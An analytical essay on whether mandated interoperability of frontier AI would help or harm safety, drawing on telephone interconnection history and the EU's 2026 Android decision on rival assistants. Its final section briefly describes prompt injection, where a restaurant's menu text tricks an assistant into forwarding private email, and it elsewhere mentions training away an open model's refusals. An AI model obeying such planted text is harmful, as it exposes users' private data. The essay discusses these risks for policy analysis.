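# Would mandated interoperability of frontier AI systems help or harm safety?

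## What would be mandated, and what counts as safety?

Mandated interoperability is a legal duty on a firm to let other firms' products connect to its own. Governments have imposed such duties on telephone companies, banks and the makers of mobile operating systems, mostly to help smaller competitors. Some scholars and officials now want similar duties for artificial intelligence. The dispute is over how such a duty would affect safety if it applied to frontier AI systems, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time and the software through which people use them.

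The question has no single answer because "mandated interoperability" and "safety" can each mean several things. Interoperability is the ability of systems made by different firms to exchange data and use each other's functions, and a government could mandate very different forms of it. One order might let a rival's assistant respond when someone holds down a phone's home button, without giving the rival any part of an AI model. Another might require a developer to publish a model's trained parameters, which would make the whole model available to anyone. Safety also covers more than one kind of risk. A rule that weakened one company's hold on the most capable AI might make it harder for that company to abuse its position, but might also increase the number of people able to do harm with that AI.

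Vertical interoperability joins different layers of a service, such as a phone's operating system and an assistant that runs on it. Horizontal interoperability joins services of the same kind, such as two messaging services or two AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks using software, accounts or other tools). Policy writers also apply the word "interoperability" to regulation. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes technical interoperability, a connection between systems, from regulatory interoperability, a deliberate overlap between different authorities' rules. The dispute over mandates concerns technical interoperability.

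### How a frontier model reaches a user

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) trace what happens when someone asks ChatGPT for a joke. ChatGPT is an application that passes the request to a model, GPT-4 in their example. The model runs on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, and Azure runs on chips that Nvidia designs and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes.

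Chips do the arithmetic for AI systems, and cloud companies rent out data centres full of them. A developer makes a model by running large amounts of data through these computers and adjusting a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the output is useful. For practical purposes the weights are the model, since anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run it. Most leading developers keep the weights of their best models private and sell access through an API (application programming interface), a documented way for one program to call another. The customer's program sends a request to the developer's model and gets back only the answer. Other developers publish the weights on a model hub, a site where anyone can download them. Applications can be built on either arrangement. People use these applications on a device whose operating system determines which programs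 may listen for a spoken command, read the screen or press buttons in other apps.

Several firms occupy more than one layer. Google sells cloud computing, trains the Gemini models and controls the Android operating system. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) points out that models from different companies may still depend on the same cloud provider or chip supplier. Competition also varies by layer. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* counts 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024, but describes chips and cloud computing as structurally concentrated. Any claim that "AI" is too concentrated, or that a mandate would open it up, therefore needs to specify the layer.

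### Five possible mandates

| Mandate | Example | What the rival receives |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a device or operating system | A phone must respond to the wake word of whichever assistant the user installs | Use of device functions, such as the microphone, the screen contents and control of apps |
| Selling model access | A developer must sell API access to a competitor on the terms it gives similar customers | The model's answers |
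| Portability | A chatbot company must send a user's conversation history to a rival when the user asks | That user's data, settings and stored context |
| Common protocols between agents | One firm's travel agent program must be able to place a request with another firm's payment agent | A shared message format and a channel for requests |
| Disclosure of weights | A developer must post its model's parameters for download | The model itself |

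The orders differ most in what the original firm can still monitor, refuse or withdraw afterwards.

When a government requires the owner of a phone's operating system to admit rival AI assistants, each rival supplies its own model and gains use of the phone. The owner keeps a good deal of control because the rival's actions still pass through the operating system. The European Union's 2026 decision on Android is the main example. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, users choose which assistants get access to which features, and Google may reserve five sensitive features, including the automation of tasks inside other apps, for assistants that meet privacy, security and integrity standards. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal commentary, notes that Google can also revoke a rival's certification, or suspend the rival temporarily if there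 is consistent evidence of immediate harm to users. Google cannot inspect the reasoning of a model that runs on the rival's own servers. Applications can also control whether rival assistants reach users. Notebookcheck, a technology news site, reports that ChatGPT returned to WhatsApp after EU action against WhatsApp's owner, Meta.

A developer that sells access to a model keeps the weights, so it can log each request, block dangerous ones, cap the volume and close an account. A neutrality rule, meaning a duty not to discriminate unreasonably among similar customers in access, price or quality, would narrow the grounds on which it may do so. Narechania and Sitaraman want to extend a body of utility law to foundation models and APIs. Under that law, most platforms must serve all comers, with limited exceptions, so much would depend on whether a safety concern counts as an exception. Even when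 the developer may close an account, doing so does not undo distillation, in which a customer trains its own model on the answers it has bought.

A portability rule does not give a rival any part of the model. The principles in the Data Transfer Initiative's *The path forward for AI personal data portability* (2025) cover personal data, which users should be able to download or send directly to another service, and exclude training data and model weights. The original firm can check that a request really comes from the user, but it cannot take the data back once it has been copied. Chat histories may contain private medical or financial details, so the main risk comes from the recipient. In *A turning point for AI portability* (March 2026), the Initiative asked whether services would mislead users into transferring sensitive histories without safeguards, and judged that practice still fell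 short of its principles. *AI & Data Portability* describes a remedy the Initiative is still developing, a registry that would vet both services before the data moves.

Common protocols let different firms' programs communicate, and firms already use some by choice. According to an article from Cambridge's Bennett School (2025), mainstream services are building with MCP (Model Context Protocol), which links models to outside tools and data, and A2A (Agent2Agent), which links agents to one another. A weak legal mandate could require a firm to support a protocol but let it choose its partners. A strong one could require it to accept requests from any agent that follows the protocol and to justify each refusal. Under either mandate, a firm can log what reaches its own systems, but it may not see the whole chain when a task passes through several companies' agents.

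Disclosing weights is different because nobody can recall them once they are published. The developer can no longer log what people do with the model, refuse a user or switch the model off. Anyone with the hardware can alter it, for instance by training away its refusals of dangerous requests. A developer that finds a serious flaw in a model behind an API can fix or withdraw the model for every customer, but old copies of an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, stay in use. Similarly, a government can end access to a phone by amending the order that opened it, but repealing an order to publish weights does not retrieve them. Exported chat histories and distilled models are also hard to retrieve, but an exported history exposes one person's data, and a distilled model usually reproduces only part of what the original can do.

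Perhaps for this reason, firms that favour openness mostly ask for the freedom to publish. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, describes a letter signed in the summer of 2026 in which Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organisations argued for open-weight models and asked policymakers for targeted measures instead of sweeping restrictions. Slater also observes that many safety proposals assume a company controls distribution and can govern what happens downstream, which is often untrue of open source development. Britain's competition and data protection regulators, in the DRCF's *Harnessing Innovation and Growth Opportunities from AI Foundation Models*, leave the choice between open and closed release to firms. The closest proposal to a mandate comes from *Position* (2025), a paper on safety research, which would require leading developers to release small "analog" models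 distilled from their large ones, but not the frontier weights themselves. Outside researchers could test safety methods on the small models, and developers could then transfer what worked to the large ones.

Mandates could also apply to the inputs to AI development rather than to the models themselves. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest rules to make switching between cloud platforms easier, and compulsory federated learning, in which competitors train a shared model while each keeps its own data. The effect of these proposals on safety is harder to trace.

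### Four kinds of safety harm

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to hurt others, for example by getting help with a biological weapon or with breaking into a hospital's network. Mandates would affect misuse mainly through proliferation, the spread of a dangerous capability to more people or organisations.

Accidents and security failures happen against the user's wishes. An assistant with control of a phone might order the wrong medicine, or a thief might use hidden text on a web page to trick it into forwarding private email. Google's complaint about the Android decision concerns this kind of harm. Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026), who are security managers at Google, write in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI* that the final measures undermine Android's security.

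Loss of control means that AI systems pursue goals that neither their developers nor their users chose, and people can no longer correct or stop them. For this risk, the relevant questions are how many developers can build such systems, how careful each one is, and whether a fault in one firm's agents can spread to another's.

Concentration of power is the harm that arises when a company, a government or a small group uses its command of AI to dominate others and escape accountability. Narechania and Sitaraman fear that a few AI companies will gain outsized influence over public information and politics. Marciniak describes a milder condition, "private governance", in which a provider's terms determine what research its customers may do or when they lose their accounts, and the people affected have little room to negotiate. He does not treat concentration as a violation of rights in itself.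 Concentration belongs on the list of harms, even though many people would not call it a safety matter, because much of the safety case for mandates rests on it and leaving it out would decide the question in advance.

The scale of harm matters as much as the kind. Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control over AI, or an illegitimate seizure of power. A stolen email archive is a real security failure, but the harm is far smaller, so evidence that phone makers can prevent such thefts is little help in judging whether catastrophic risks can be contained.

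Competitive pressure may cause several of these harms, since a developer that fears its rivals might cut corners. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), a paper on competition law, cites the worry about a "race to the bottom on safety" and proposes ways for frontier developers to cooperate without defeating the aims of competition policy. A government could adjust competition law in this way with or without an interoperability mandate.

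### Who favours mandates and who objects

In July 2024 the heads of four competition authorities in the EU, the UK and the US issued the *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products* (Vestager, Cardell and colleagues, 2024). They worried that a few companies would control key inputs such as chips and data, that large digital firms would extend their existing power into AI, and that these firms would use partnerships to neutralise challengers. They expected competition and innovation to increase as AI products, services and inputs became more interoperable, and promised to scrutinise closely "any claims that interoperability requires sacrifices to privacy and security".

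That statement created no duties, and three of its four signatories (Margrethe Vestager, Jonathan Kanter and Lina Khan) have since left their posts. The officials discussed deception, privacy and the exposure of business data, but not weapons or loss of control over AI. They warned about firms that use privacy and security as an excuse to keep rivals out. It is unclear how they would have treated an objection based on proliferation.

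Supporters of mandates do not all want the same one. Narechania's *Understanding market concentration in the AI supply chain* backs interoperability standards for cloud services and non-discrimination rules for access to proprietary models. *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, praises the draft Android measures as well targeted. Supporting measures that open a device implies nothing about selling access to frontier models. The OECD advises governments in general terms to promote interoperability.

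The objectors are also a mixed group. *Comments to the European Commission Regarding Its Proposed Measures for Interoperability* (2026), from the US think tank ITIF, argues that the draft Android measures exceeded their legal scope because they promote competition in AI services that are distinct from the operating system. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, warns that early rules for AI applications could discourage innovation before markets settle. These are legal and economic arguments, whereas Google's is about security. Google has an obvious commercial interest in the outcome, so its technical claims need checking on their merits.

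### What the law requires in December 2026

No EU or US law currently requires developers to interconnect frontier models, sell rivals access to them or publish their weights.

The nearest rule is the EU's Digital Markets Act, which applies to "gatekeepers", firms the European Commission designates because their platforms are an important route between businesses and users. Under the Act, Google must give other developers free and effective interoperability with Android features. The July 2026 decision specifies what Google must do for 11 features that AI services use, and Google has until August 2027 to comply with most of it. One part comes close to requiring model access, because Google must let rival assistants use the Gemini Nano models on the phone on the same terms as its own services. This duty does not cover the larger Gemini models in Google's data centres. The European Commission's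 *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) also announces a separate decision on search, which requires Google to share anonymised search data with eligible competitors from January 2027, including AI chatbots that offer search.

In its first review of the Act, the European Commission sought views on AI through a dedicated questionnaire but decided not to add generative AI to the list of covered services for now, according to Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes*. The Open Markets Institute, an antimonopoly group, called the review a missed opportunity on cloud and AI. Slaughter and May's *Digital Markets Act* describes investigations into whether Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure should become gatekeepers, but the Commission had not designated any cloud provider at the time of the review.

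Portability has more legal support than the other four mandates. As the Bennett School article notes, data protection law in much of the world already gives users rights to obtain and transfer their personal data, though some fear that AI companies will try to lock users in anyway.

In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. All three contain "interoperability" provisions, but these do not concern technical connections between AI systems. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that they let a developer meet certain state duties by complying with equivalent federal standards. The closest American statute on technical connection is the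 *Utah Digital Choice Act*, in effect since July 2026, which covers open protocols through which social media services can share a user's personal data, but not access to AI models.

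## What followed when telephone companies had to interconnect?

Telephone companies argued that interoperability was unsafe long before AI developers did. For much of the twentieth century AT&T, which ran most of the US telephone system, said that other firms' equipment would damage the network and spoil the service for everyone. Regulators and courts opened the network anyway, in stages, so the US experience is a test of that argument. There were also serious security failures, most of which came from the way telephone companies trusted one another, not from the equipment that customers plugged in.

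### A promise to interconnect in 1913

When Alexander Graham Bell's patents began to expire in 1893, independent telephone companies entered the market. In *Remarks of FCC Commissioner Ajit Pai at TechFreedom's Forum*, a speech critical of regulation, Pai (2013) counts more than 3,000 within a decade and puts AT&T's market share at 95% in 1894 and 49% in 1907. AT&T responded by buying rivals, and the Department of Justice sued. On 19 December 1913, AT&T vice president Nathan Kingsbury offered a settlement by letter. AT&T would sell its stake in the telegraph company Western Union, stop acquiring independent telephone companies and connect its long-distance lines to theirs. In *Woodrow Wilson to James Clark McReynolds*, President Wilson (1913) found it "very gratifying" that AT&T had volunteered to adjust to competition.

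Competition still declined. Pai argues that the promise to interconnect helped AT&T, because independent companies that could reach the whole country over its lines had little reason to help build a rival long-distance network. The terms also required the independents to use AT&T's lines wherever they could. Meanwhile, AT&T and the independents swapped territories so that each territory had only one company. According to the online History of Computer Communications, AT&T bought about 104,000 telephone stations in 1918 and sold about 112,000. Congress ended the arrangement in 1921 by allowing mergers with official approval, and the federal regulator approved 271 of 274 proposed acquisitions over the next 13 years. AT&T eventually held 98% of the long-distance market, according to Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance*.

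Interconnection was only one cause of this, since Congress and the regulator had also come to favour consolidation. Still, the episode suggests that an order to connect need not weaken the dominant firm, because smaller companies can end up depending on it.

### From AT&T's veto to a technical standard

AT&T's tariffs, the terms of service it filed with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), banned customers from attaching any device that the telephone company had not supplied. One such device was the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that snapped onto the telephone so that people nearby could not overhear the speaker. Its maker complained to the FCC in 1948. According to History of Computer Communications, AT&T replied that the device harmed the public as well as its owner, because anyone in the country might get a call from a Hush-A-Phone user and hear distorted speech.

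The FCC sided with AT&T in 1955, but a federal appeals court reversed the decision in *Hush-a-Phone Corporation v. United States of America* (D.C. Circuit, 1956). The judges noted that the FCC itself had found no physical damage to the network. The Hush-a-Phone could make a voice quieter by up to 13 decibels, but only the two people on the call noticed, and a caller could get the same effect by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece. The court held that customers had a right to use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental".

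AT&T made a broader argument in the next case, which concerned the Carterfone, a device that linked telephone calls to two-way radios when an operator placed the handset in its cradle. According to the FCC's *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968), AT&T claimed that a company responsible for the whole system needed absolute control over every part of it. It said outside equipment would divide responsibility for making the system work, and would slow improvement because its makers would resist any change that made their products obsolete.

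The FCC found no adequate evidence for either claim and struck down the ban. Telephone companies could still exclude devices that caused actual harm. They could also set reasonable technical standards and revise them as the network changed, and owners of outdated devices would have to rebuild them or stop using them. The Supreme Court of California later read the decision as requiring the telephone company to show that a device harmed the network or probably would.

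Engineers took the danger more seriously than the FCC's decision might suggest. The FCC asked for a technical study, which was produced by a panel that included staff from AT&T, Bell Laboratories, Xerox and Univac. The National Academy of Sciences' *A Technical Analysis of the Common Carrier/User Interconnections Area* (1970) concluded that uncontrolled interconnection would harm the network. For example, a customer sending computer data could reduce errors by transmitting a stronger signal, but this would interfere with other people's calls. Faulty equipment could also put dangerous voltages on lines that repair workers had to touch. But the panel thought that engineers could specify these harms precisely enough for people of ordinary technical competence to prevent them. It concluded that either a protective device between the customer's equipment and the line or a programme of standards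 and enforced certification would work.

AT&T had already chosen protective devices, which it supplied and charged for. By 1974 there were nearly a hundred kinds, according to History of Computer Communications' *The FCC, Jurisdictional Disputes and Direct Connection of CPE*. The same account describes the closest thing to a test of AT&T's claim at the time. In April 1973 state regulators published a study of 1,523 equipment problems and concluded that customers' own equipment had made telephone service worse. Five weeks later the FCC reported that the data showed no statistically meaningful difference between customers' equipment and the telephone companies'. Neither finding settled whether direct connection was safe, because the tariffs still required a protective device on the line.

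In 1975 the FCC adopted the panel's other method, in rules known as Part 68. A manufacturer registered each model of telephone or answering machine by showing that it met technical limits, and customers could then plug it directly into the line. Unregistered equipment still needed AT&T's protective device. The rules also covered the telephone companies' own equipment, which made it harder for them to hold rivals to a stricter standard.

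The Fourth Circuit upheld the FCC's registration programme in *North Carolina Utilities Commission v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977). By then much of the opposition was about money. The dissenting judge cited AT&T's estimate that registration would cost it $94 million in the first year, and complained that the FCC had not examined whether ordinary subscribers would pay for wider interconnection through higher bills.

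Part 68 of the FCC's rules works because it defines harm narrowly. The FCC's *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review of Adopting Technical Criteria and Approving Terminal Equipment* (2001) lists four kinds: electrical hazards to telephone workers, damage to the companies' equipment, malfunction of their billing equipment, and worse service for people who are not on the call. Engineers could turn these into measurements. For example, one limit in the FCC's *Hazardous voltage limitations* barred even faulty equipment from putting more than 70 volts on the line for longer than a second, except for signalling.

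Such tests mattered because entrants could be wrong about their own products. History of Computer Communications describes an answering machine that ran on four batteries, which the FCC's staff assumed could not harm the network. Its design turned out to be faulty and could harm the network under some conditions. The manufacturer solved the problem by building a protective circuit from AT&T into every machine.

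The FCC's *Part 68* (2026) credits the rules with lower prices and a wide range of new equipment. If a device causes harm, or is about to, the telephone company may temporarily cut off service, and product labels help trace the firm responsible. After more than two decades of registration, the FCC was confident enough to replace about 130 pages of technical criteria with a few pages of principles. It left the details to an industry council and let manufacturers declare their own compliance. It expected no measurable increase in the risk to the network. This record is hard to reconcile with AT&T's claim that it needed control of every part, but it is not evidence for uncontrolled connection, which the FCC never allowed.

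### Renting the network to competitors

Part 68 let customers attach equipment at the edge of the network. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 went much further by requiring telephone companies to connect to direct competitors and, in some cases, rent them parts of their networks.

Section 251 requires every carrier to interconnect with other carriers, directly or indirectly, according to the current text in PolicyRisk's *Title 47, Telegraphs, Telephones, and Radiotelegraphs*. It places heavier duties on incumbents, the companies that already provided local service in 1996. Under section 251 of the U.S. Code (2011), an incumbent must let a competitor connect at any technically feasible point, with a connection at least as good as the one it gives itself and on terms that are just, reasonable and non-discriminatory. The incumbent must also rent out separate pieces of its network, known as "unbundled"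 access. One such piece is the local loop, the wire between a customer's home and the telephone exchange.

Both sides have to negotiate in good faith, a duty reproduced in OpenJurist's *Part II*. If they fail to agree, section 252 lets either ask the state regulator to arbitrate and set prices based on cost. The FCC's rules under the Act let incumbents refuse connections that threatened the network's reliability, but only if they proved to the state regulator, by clear and convincing evidence, that the harm would be specific and significant.

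Entrants gained customers for about nine years and then lost some of them. The table counts ordinary telephone lines and leaves out mobile phones.

| Date | Incumbents' lines (millions) | Entrants' lines (millions) | Entrants' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2002 | 163 | 25 | 13% |
| December 2004 | 145.1 | 32.9 | 18.5% |
| June 2005 | 144.1 | 34.1 | 19.1% |
| December 2006 | 138.8 | 28.7 | 17.1% |
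| December 2007 | 129.7 | 28.7 | 18.1% |

All of these are official counts. The 2004 and 2006 counts come directly from the FCC, including its *Federal Communications Commission Releases Data on Local Telephone Competition*, and the 2002 count comes from Converge Digest's *CLEC Lines Increased by 14%*. Telecompetitor's *CLECs Losing Local Loop Market Share* identifies June 2005 as the peak.

At that peak, most of the entrants' lines ran over wires they did not own. Converge Digest's *Mobile Surpasses Fixed Lines in US* reports that only 9.1 million of their 34.1 million lines used their own local loops. By the end of 2007, lines on their own loops had risen to 11.7 million, of which 8.4 million were cable connections, according to Converge Digest's *Latest FCC Data*. Over the same period, their lines over other companies' loops fell from 25 million to 17 million.

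In early 2005, after a court defeat, the FCC stopped requiring incumbents to rent out the switching equipment that many entrants needed to serve households. The decline therefore does not show that the mandate failed while it was in force. It does suggest that much of the competition the mandate created could not survive without it, and that cable companies with their own wires were more secure. Pai goes further and argues that the competition that mattered came from mobile phones, internet calling and cable, none of which regulators had planned.

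The effect on investment is harder to establish. Incumbents argued that companies would not build networks they had to share at regulated prices, and that entrants would rent facilities they might otherwise have built. In *Verizon v. FCC* (2002), the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's pricing method, citing the entrants' own figure of $55 billion spent on new facilities between 1996 and 2000. But those were boom years for the whole industry, and many entrants went bankrupt soon after. Neither the spending nor the bankruptcies show what companies would have built without the Act.

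The Supreme Court was much more skeptical of forced sharing two years later in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). Trinko, a New York law firm, bought its telephone service from AT&T, by then an entrant in the local market. It sued Verizon, the incumbent, alleging that Verizon handled rivals' orders badly to drive their customers away. The Court held that breaking the 1996 Act's sharing rules did not in itself violate antitrust law. Justice Scalia wrote that compelling a firm to share the source of its advantage may reduce both its own and its rivals' incentive to invest. He added that judges would have to act as "central planners" who set prices and terms, and that forced negotiations might help competitors collude.

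*Trinko* left the Act's own duties in place and did not concern security. Its main lesson for later mandates is that a duty to share needs a regulator able to settle disputes over price and quality for as long as the duty lasts. American courts are reluctant to do that job under general antitrust law.

### When telephone companies trusted one another

The worst security failures involved signalling, the messages that telephone companies exchange to set up calls, bill for them and locate mobile phones. The older long-distance network sent these signals as tones on the same line as the conversation. *Kenneth Herbert Hanna and Nathan Modell v. United States of America* (1968), a Fifth Circuit criminal appeal, describes a "blue box" that imitated the tones to let callers make long-distance calls without leaving a billing record. AT&T's tariffs still banned outside devices at the time, so no interconnection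 mandate caused the fraud, and the ban did not stop people who were willing to break it.

In the 1970s, engineers developed a replacement called Signalling System No. 7, or SS7, which defeated the blue box by moving the signals to a separate channel that callers could not reach. But SS7 had no built-in way to check that a message came from the operator named in it, or that the operator had a proper reason to send it. Its designers worked for a small group of large, closely regulated companies that knew one another, and they assumed that any connected operator was honest.

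Membership then grew far beyond that group as governments opened telephone markets to competition, mobile operators signed roaming agreements around the world, and some operators leased their network addresses to outside firms. A dishonest member, or an intruder in an honest member's systems, could request a phone's location from another network or divert the phone's messages. Researchers demonstrated this publicly in 2014. In 2017 a German operator confirmed that criminals had intercepted security codes that banks sent by text message and emptied customers' accounts.

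The problem is smaller now but far from solved. Many operators filter suspicious signalling messages, and the standards for 5G include stronger checks between networks. But older systems remain in use because phones still have to roam on to networks that depend on them. In July 2025 the security company Enea reported that a surveillance firm had been getting past some operators' filters since late 2024. Britain's telecoms regulator, Ofcom, has instead restricted who can get access. In April 2025 it banned new leases of the network addresses that give outsiders access and ordered most existing leases to end by April 2026.

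Mandates explain only part of this. Laws that opened telephone markets, including the 1996 Act, increased the number of companies with a right to connect, but much of the international exposure came from roaming agreements and address leases, which were commercial choices. The underlying fault was a protocol designed on the assumption that every member would act in good faith. Even a small, closed group would have been vulnerable to one corrupt employee or one operator controlled by a hostile government. Wider access, whether or not the law required it, made that fault much easier to exploit.

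Caller ID followed a similar course. Internet telephony made it easy for callers to supply a false number, and the receiving company usually displayed whatever number arrived. The industry responded with a pair of standards known as STIR/SHAKEN. The company where a call starts attaches a digital signature that states how sure it is that the caller may use the number, and the receiving company checks the signature. Congress required call authentication in a 2019 law, and large US carriers had to adopt the standards in the internet-based parts of their networks by June 2021.

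Older equipment cannot pass the signature along, and in April 2025 the FCC was still only proposing rules to cover that part of the network. A valid signature also does not guarantee that a call is honest, since a fraudster can obtain a real number. The FCC therefore also excludes some providers. In August 2025 it removed more than 1,200 voice providers from its Robocall Mitigation Database because of deficient filings, and other companies may not accept calls directly from a provider that is not listed there.

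The legal duty to complete calls added to the harm from nuisance and fraudulent calls. An interconnected network works only if carriers complete each other's calls, so the FCC had long treated blocking them as generally unlawful. This gave a carrier that could see likely fraud a legal reason to hesitate before blocking a call. In 2017 the FCC let carriers block calls from plainly invalid numbers, and in 2019 it let them block other suspected nuisance calls unless the customer opted out. These exceptions fixed the problem while keeping the general duty in place.

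### What carries over to AI

The telephone record bears most directly on orders to open a device or operating system. Connecting a rival assistant to a phone's microphone is like connecting a rival handset to a telephone line. Engineers can list the functions either one needs, test how it behaves and disconnect it if it misbehaves. Part 68 is a reasonable model for that kind of mandate, and the EU's Android decision already lets Google insist on standards for the most sensitive features. The match is imperfect because an assistant's behaviour, unlike a handset's voltage, varies with what people ask of it.

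An order to sell model access differs from an order to connect telephone calls. A call carries a message between people who must then act on it themselves, while access to a frontier model hands over a capability, such as writing software or planning an experiment. Unbundling is the closest telephone precedent, since the entrant rents something valuable from its competitor. But a local loop can only carry signals, and the entrant keeps nothing when the lease ends, whereas a buyer of model access can keep part of the capability through distillation. The telephone record offers no precedent for an order to publish weights, because telephone companies could disconnect everything the law made them connect, while published weights can't be withdrawn.

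Harm from a general-purpose model is also much harder to specify. The FCC could reduce the danger to four categories and a set of electrical limits because it knew what a telephone line was for. No comparable limit exists for a model that answers a chemistry student and a would-be poisoner through the same API. Narechania and Sitaraman respond to the worry that the technology moves too fast to regulate by arguing that the basic organisation of the AI supply chain is fairly stable even while the products improve. That stability may be enough for setting prices and terms of access, but it helps less with safety testing, since the next model may be able to do things that the tests for the last one never covered.

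SS7 is the better guide for common protocols between AI agents. A protocol that begins among a few reputable firms should not rely on their reputations, because a mandate or ordinary commercial growth will bring in others. Designers can build in authentication from the start, and a law that requires firms to accept requests can also let them refuse suspicious ones, a right that telephone carriers lacked for years. Authentication has limits, as STIR/SHAKEN shows, because a firm can know which company's agent sent a request without knowing whether the request is harmful.

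The burden of proof is the hardest part of the telephone precedent to apply to AI. AT&T's vague warnings about the network turned out to be mostly wrong, and regulators were right to ask for evidence. They could safely wait for it because a bad telephone would spoil some calls, or at worst injure a repair worker, before the company disconnected it. The same burden of proof suits disputes about AI assistants on phones. But if a mandate might help someone build a biological weapon, waiting for proof of actual harm would be reckless, and a regulator would have to act on tests and forecasts that are much less certain than a voltage reading.

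## What does the Digital Markets Act open to rival AI assistants?

The EU's Digital Markets Act puts a burden on operating system makers similar to the one the Carterfone decision put on telephone companies, which had to justify each exclusion. Article 6(7) of the Act requires gatekeepers to provide free and effective interoperability with the hardware and software features that their own services use. According to Wolters Kluwer's *All for One and One for None*, this duty applies to Google for Android, Apple for iOS and iPadOS, and Microsoft for Windows. It applies without proof that the gatekeeper broke competition law. Bruegel (2026) counts this as an advantage because antitrust cases can take a decade to produce a remedy.

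A gatekeeper may still take "strictly necessary and proportionate" measures to keep interoperability from compromising the integrity of its operating system, virtual assistant or features, but it has to justify them. The Act does not define integrity. Engineers generally use the word to mean that a system works as intended and nobody has tampered with it, which is narrower than safety. An assistant that copies a phone owner's messages to a careless company's servers may harm the owner while leaving the phone's software intact. One of the main legal questions about AI assistants is whether the exception covers such harm.

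Article 6(7) does not list particular features, so the Commission can open specification proceedings to spell out what one gatekeeper must do. It publishes draft measures, invites comments and adopts a final decision within six months, according to its consultation on Android. The decision is binding, but the Commission does not use it to accuse the gatekeeper of breaking the law or to fine it. A gatekeeper that ignored the decision could face separate proceedings and a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

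### What Google must open

The European Commission opened its case on Android in January 2026 and adopted its decision on 16 July. Its main concern was distribution. About 60% of mobile users in Europe have Android devices, according to the Commission, and Google had kept many of the functions that make an assistant useful almost exclusively for Gemini. The decision covers 11 features in four groups.

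| Group | Feature | What a rival assistant could do | May Google require certification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invocation | Long press on the home button | Open on top of whatever is on the screen | No |
| Invocation | Always-on wake word | Respond to its name, even with the screen off | No |
| Context | Centralised access to app data | Search data that apps store on the phone and agree to share | Yes |
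| Context | Context-aware intelligence | Use the screen's contents or the phone's location to offer help unasked | Yes |
| Context | Ambient data | Receive a live stream from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers | No |
| Actions | Structured integration | Use functions that apps offer, such as "send a message" | Yes |
| Actions | Screen automation | Operate an app in a separate window, as a person would | Yes |
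| Actions | System integration | Change settings, such as turning off Bluetooth | Yes |
| Resources | Google's on-device models | Call the small Gemini Nano models on the phone | No |
| Resources | The rival's own on-device models | Run its own model on the phone's hardware | No |
| Resources | Background execution | Keep working while the user does something else | No |

Wolters Kluwer counts twelve features because its table lists "integration with first-party services" separately. The Commission instead includes access to Gmail, Google Calendar, Maps and several other Google apps under structured integration, so the two lists probably have the same scope. The April draft had a thirteenth feature, proactive suggestions. It was removed as a separate feature but remains partly covered, because the Commission expects rivals to build such suggestions themselves using context-aware intelligence.

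Google must provide all of this on other manufacturers' Android devices as well as its own, and may not reserve it for the phone's default assistant. Whenever Google adds a function to one of the 11 features, rivals must get it at the same time as Google's own services. This is a disadvantage for safety, because a careful firm might release a risky new function through its own assistant first, watch for problems and give other firms access later. Google can still run private tests, but it can no longer release a function to the public through Gemini first to watch for problems.

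Google must make most of the features work for rivals in Android 18, by 1 August 2027 at the latest. It has until Android 19, and no later than 1 August 2028, to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once. The draft had set deadlines in early 2027.

Two of the features require the app's agreement as well as the user's consent. An assistant can search only the data that an app has chosen to share, and can call only the functions that the app has chosen to offer. The Commission's description of screen automation mentions the user's consent but not the app's. So if a bank refused to offer assistants a payment function, an assistant might still be able to press the buttons in the bank's app, unless the bank had a technical way to block it.

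### Ordering a meal through a rival assistant

One of the Commission's examples is an assistant that orders food from a restaurant, possibly when told only "as usual". Suppose a user has installed a rival assistant and granted it the permissions it requests.

Google must let rivals install their own wake-word models, which are small sound models that listen all the time for one phrase and wake the rest of the assistant when they detect it. If the model mistakes another phrase for its wake word, the assistant may record a private conversation. Apple (2026), which has to meet the same legal duty for its own phones, raised the concern of accidental and unauthorised audio capture in its response to the draft measures. The risk will grow somewhat in 2028, when several assistants can listen at once, because each can make this mistake.

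The assistant then has to work out what "as usual" means. If the delivery app stores past orders on the phone and shares them, the assistant can get them through centralised data access. Otherwise it could open the app and read the order history off the screen. Either way it learns the user's address and eating habits, which can reveal an illness or a religion. Many assistants run their models on the developer's servers, so this information may leave the phone. Android can control what an assistant collects but not what the developer does with the data afterwards.

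The assistant can place the order in two ways. With structured integration, the delivery app might offer a "reorder" function with fixed fields for the dish and the address, and the assistant could do only what that function allows. This is safer because the app's developer sets the limits. If the app offers no such function, the assistant can use screen automation, which means it opens the app in a separate virtual window, reads the menu and presses the buttons. It might choose the wrong dish, overlook a note about an allergy or send the food to an old address. A dishonest restaurant could also put text in its menu that the assistant mistakes for an instruction, an attack known as prompt injection. The damage depends on the assistant's other permissions. An assistant that can only order food might waste some money, but one that can also read email might forward private messages to the attacker.

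Background execution lets the assistant finish an order while the phone is in the user's pocket, so the user may not notice a mistake until the food arrives. Asking the user to confirm each order before payment would catch many of these errors but would be somewhat less convenient. Google could perhaps require this confirmation for certification, though it would have trouble defending the requirement if Gemini placed orders without asking.

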